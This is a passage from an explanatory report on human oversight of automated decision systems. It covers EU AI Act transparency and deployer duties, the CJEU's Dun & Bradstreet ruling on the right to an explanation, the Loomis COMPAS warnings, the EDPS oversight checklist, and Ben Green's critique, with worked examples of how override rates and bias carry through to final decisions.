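| Specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the data used to develop it, "when appropriate" | That a blank oxygen field counts as room air, and that the sepsis cases came from billing records |
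| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | That a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk |
| Maintenance, including software updates | When the hospital should retrain it |

Two items that mattered in earlier cases are less certain to appear. The list includes a system's intended purpose but does not expressly include the proxy it predicts. A vendor could accurately state that a tool selects patients for extra care, and a hospital might still not realise that the tool predicts cost. It would be hard for the vendor to explain how to interpret the score without mentioning this, but the hospital should ask. A vendor also can't know how often an alert will be right at a hospital whose patients it has never seen, so the hospital has to measure that itself.

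EU lawmakers also seem to have wanted deployers to understand how a high-risk AI system works. *Recital 72* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that they should be able to. Recitals explain a law's purpose but are not binding on their own. Article 13 requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

Once a system is running, deployers must also monitor it, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A supervisor will need those logs to find out which data the system received in a disputed case.

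These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to its preamble, a type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without new certification as long as its design does not change. A company that buys a hiring tool in 2029 could therefore get one that has never had to meet Article 13, and would have to ask in the contract for the information that article requires.

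### A customer's right to an explanation

EU privacy law gives some people a right to know how a system reached a decision about them. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the assessment worked. The firm told her that it had given certain personal details equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court doubted that this information was true and asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to tell her.

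In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its mathematical formula, among other things. The EU court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step was enough, because neither is a concise explanation that a customer can understand.

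The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. For example, a firm might write, "Your score was 46 and you needed 50. If you had lived at your address for two years instead of six months, it would have been 53." The customer can use this without mathematics, and if she has in fact lived there for five years, she knows what to contest. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

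The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible one. If a lender's language model refuses a loan, a reason the model writes afterwards is unlikely to be enough. The lender could change one detail of the application at a time, rerun the model and report whether the decision changes.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign off on the result. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under a 2023 ruling a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The right belongs to the customer, not the employee, but someone at the company has to understand the system well enough to write the explanation.

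### Warnings for judges and training for soldiers

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep using risk scores from a tool whose formula was secret, but restricted how they may use them. The judge who sentenced Loomis had mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-arrest, identified him as a high risk to the community. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the tool calculated it. The justices upheld his sentence but warned, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that future sentences could violate due process if judges don't fully understand the tool's limitations.

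Reports that give a judge a COMPAS score must include written warnings. According to Midpage's case summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, these include warnings about the tool's secret formula and how far the tool had been validated. Judges also learn that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

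These warnings are much better than "the tool sometimes makes mistakes" because each gives a specific reason for doubt. But a judge can't tell from them how far to discount a score. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority offenders doesn't know whether it does so by 2 percentage points or 20, or whether it has overrated this defendant. Participants who saw warnings about fake hotel reviews had a similar problem, even though their warnings included the AI's accuracy.

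For armed forces, the closest equivalent is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed. Under Provision G, states should train both the personnel who use military AI and those who approve its use until they sufficiently understand what it can and can't do, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not define "sufficiently".

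Provision G and Article 14 both warn about automation bias, but neither mentions algorithm aversion. A course that warns only against trusting a system too much could do harm in a group that already distrusts good recommendations, as the Israeli soldiers may have.

### What effective oversight takes

Understanding a system is only one of the things an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four necessary conditions. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, summarises them:

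- the system gives the overseer a way to intervene
- the overseer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions
- the overseer is free to override it when appropriate
- the overseer's intentions fit the role, for example by aiming for fair decisions

Since each condition is necessary, improving one may achieve little if another is missing. For example, an overseer who recognises 40% of a system's errors but corrects only a quarter of those, because managers disapprove of overrides, would correct just 10% of all errors.

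errors corrected = share recognised × share of those overridden

| What the employer does | Recognised | Overridden | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Trains the overseer | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Lets the overseer override freely | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Does both | 80% | 90% | 72% |

In this invented case, permission to override helps more than training that doubles the overseer's ability to recognise errors. Something similar may have happened in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each job seeker should get. According to the EDPS report, advisers could officially override it but had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides, and a better explanation of the algorithm would not have helped an adviser who wasn't allowed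 to act on it.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its recommendations into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. The checklist recommends training on a system's limits and known failures, plain-language summaries of its logic, a maximum workload for each shift, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. When a system changes, the institution should review how people oversee it, because their earlier training may be out of date. Institutions can use the checklist to find gaps, but it is not a formal test of compliance.

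The checklist also recommends planting errors to see whether overseers catch them, which is more informative than counting overrides. An audit of a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the police were right to follow the tool or were missing its errors. If a supervisor plants 20 errors and the staff catch 14, the supervisor knows that they miss some, although 20 errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The supervisor also has to stop the planted errors from reaching real people.

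### Are the rules asking too much of people?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that better instructions to overseers will solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human appears to be in control. The policies then shift the blame for any harm from agencies and vendors to the employees who work with the system.

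The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested oversight in a setting relevant to the AI Act. According to the EDPS report's summary, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) studied 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

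If overseers follow fair and unfair advice equally often, the choice of system largely determines how fair the outcome is. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that they follow, and suppose they decide the remaining cases on their own:

gap in final decisions = *r* × gap in the AI's recommendations + (1 − *r*) × gap in people's own decisions

Suppose a lender's AI recommends approving 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff follow 80% of its recommendations and decide the remaining cases themselves, with a gap of 10 points. The final gap is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 points. With the same staff and an AI that had no gap, the final gap would be 2 points.

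This supports Green's claim about what overseers can do, at least for discrimination. The professionals may not have been careless, because a recommendation to refuse one woman a loan looks the same whether the system is fair or biased. The difference in treatment is visible only across many applicants, so a supervisor with a few hundred results could find it. Overseers are more likely to catch errors that are visible in a single case, such as the routes that went through the walls of a maze.

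Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. This would move much of the need for understanding from the employee to the people who choose the system. The EDPS agrees in part. Its checklist warns that oversight is not a "silver bullet", and that an institution should not deploy a system if people have to intervene often to keep it from doing harm.

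The AI Act addresses some of Green's criticism by giving vendors and employers duties of their own. But Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to show that overseers catch errors in practice. A deployer could meet the requirements on paper by training its staff and giving them a working stop button, even if their workload leaves them only 30 seconds per case.

### Who needs to know what

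Velasco and colleagues propose that the depth of knowledge required should depend on a person's role instead of their seniority or technical background. Everyone would learn which systems the organisation uses and the general risks, users would also learn how their own systems fail, and overseers of high-risk systems, in the top tier, would have to pass a documented assessment. The proposal also puts buyers of high-risk systems in the top tier, but its content, such as recognising malfunctions and knowing when to intervene, mainly suits overseers. Buyers need to know less about individual cases and more about the system's target and data, because a mistake in the purchase affects every case.

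The table therefore lists buyers separately. "Law" means the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027. "Evidence" means a study or documented case supports the entry, and "argument" means a reasonable inference that nobody has tested directly.

| Who | What they need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Person deciding a case | The system's capacities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the power to override it | Law (Article 14) |
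| | Which kinds of case it often gets wrong | Evidence, though warnings have had mixed results |
| | Facts about the process that predict errors in new kinds of case, such as what a blank field does | Argument |
| Supervisor | Logs, and results from monitoring the system | Law (Article 26) |
| | Whether an update has moved the errors | Evidence |
| | How many planted errors staff catch | Argument, with support from the EDPS |
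| Buyer or executive | The system's purpose, its tested accuracy and what is likely to reduce it | Law (Article 13, which obliges the provider to supply this) |
| | What the system predicts, and how that differs from what the organisation cares about | Evidence, from the care-management tool |
| | Whether staff will have the time and authority to correct it | Evidence, from cases such as the Polish employment offices |
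| Legislator | Whether people can do the oversight that a rule assigns to them | Argument (Green), with support from the Joint Research Centre's experiment |
| | Which explanations nobody can yet provide, such as a complete account of a large model's computation | Evidence |
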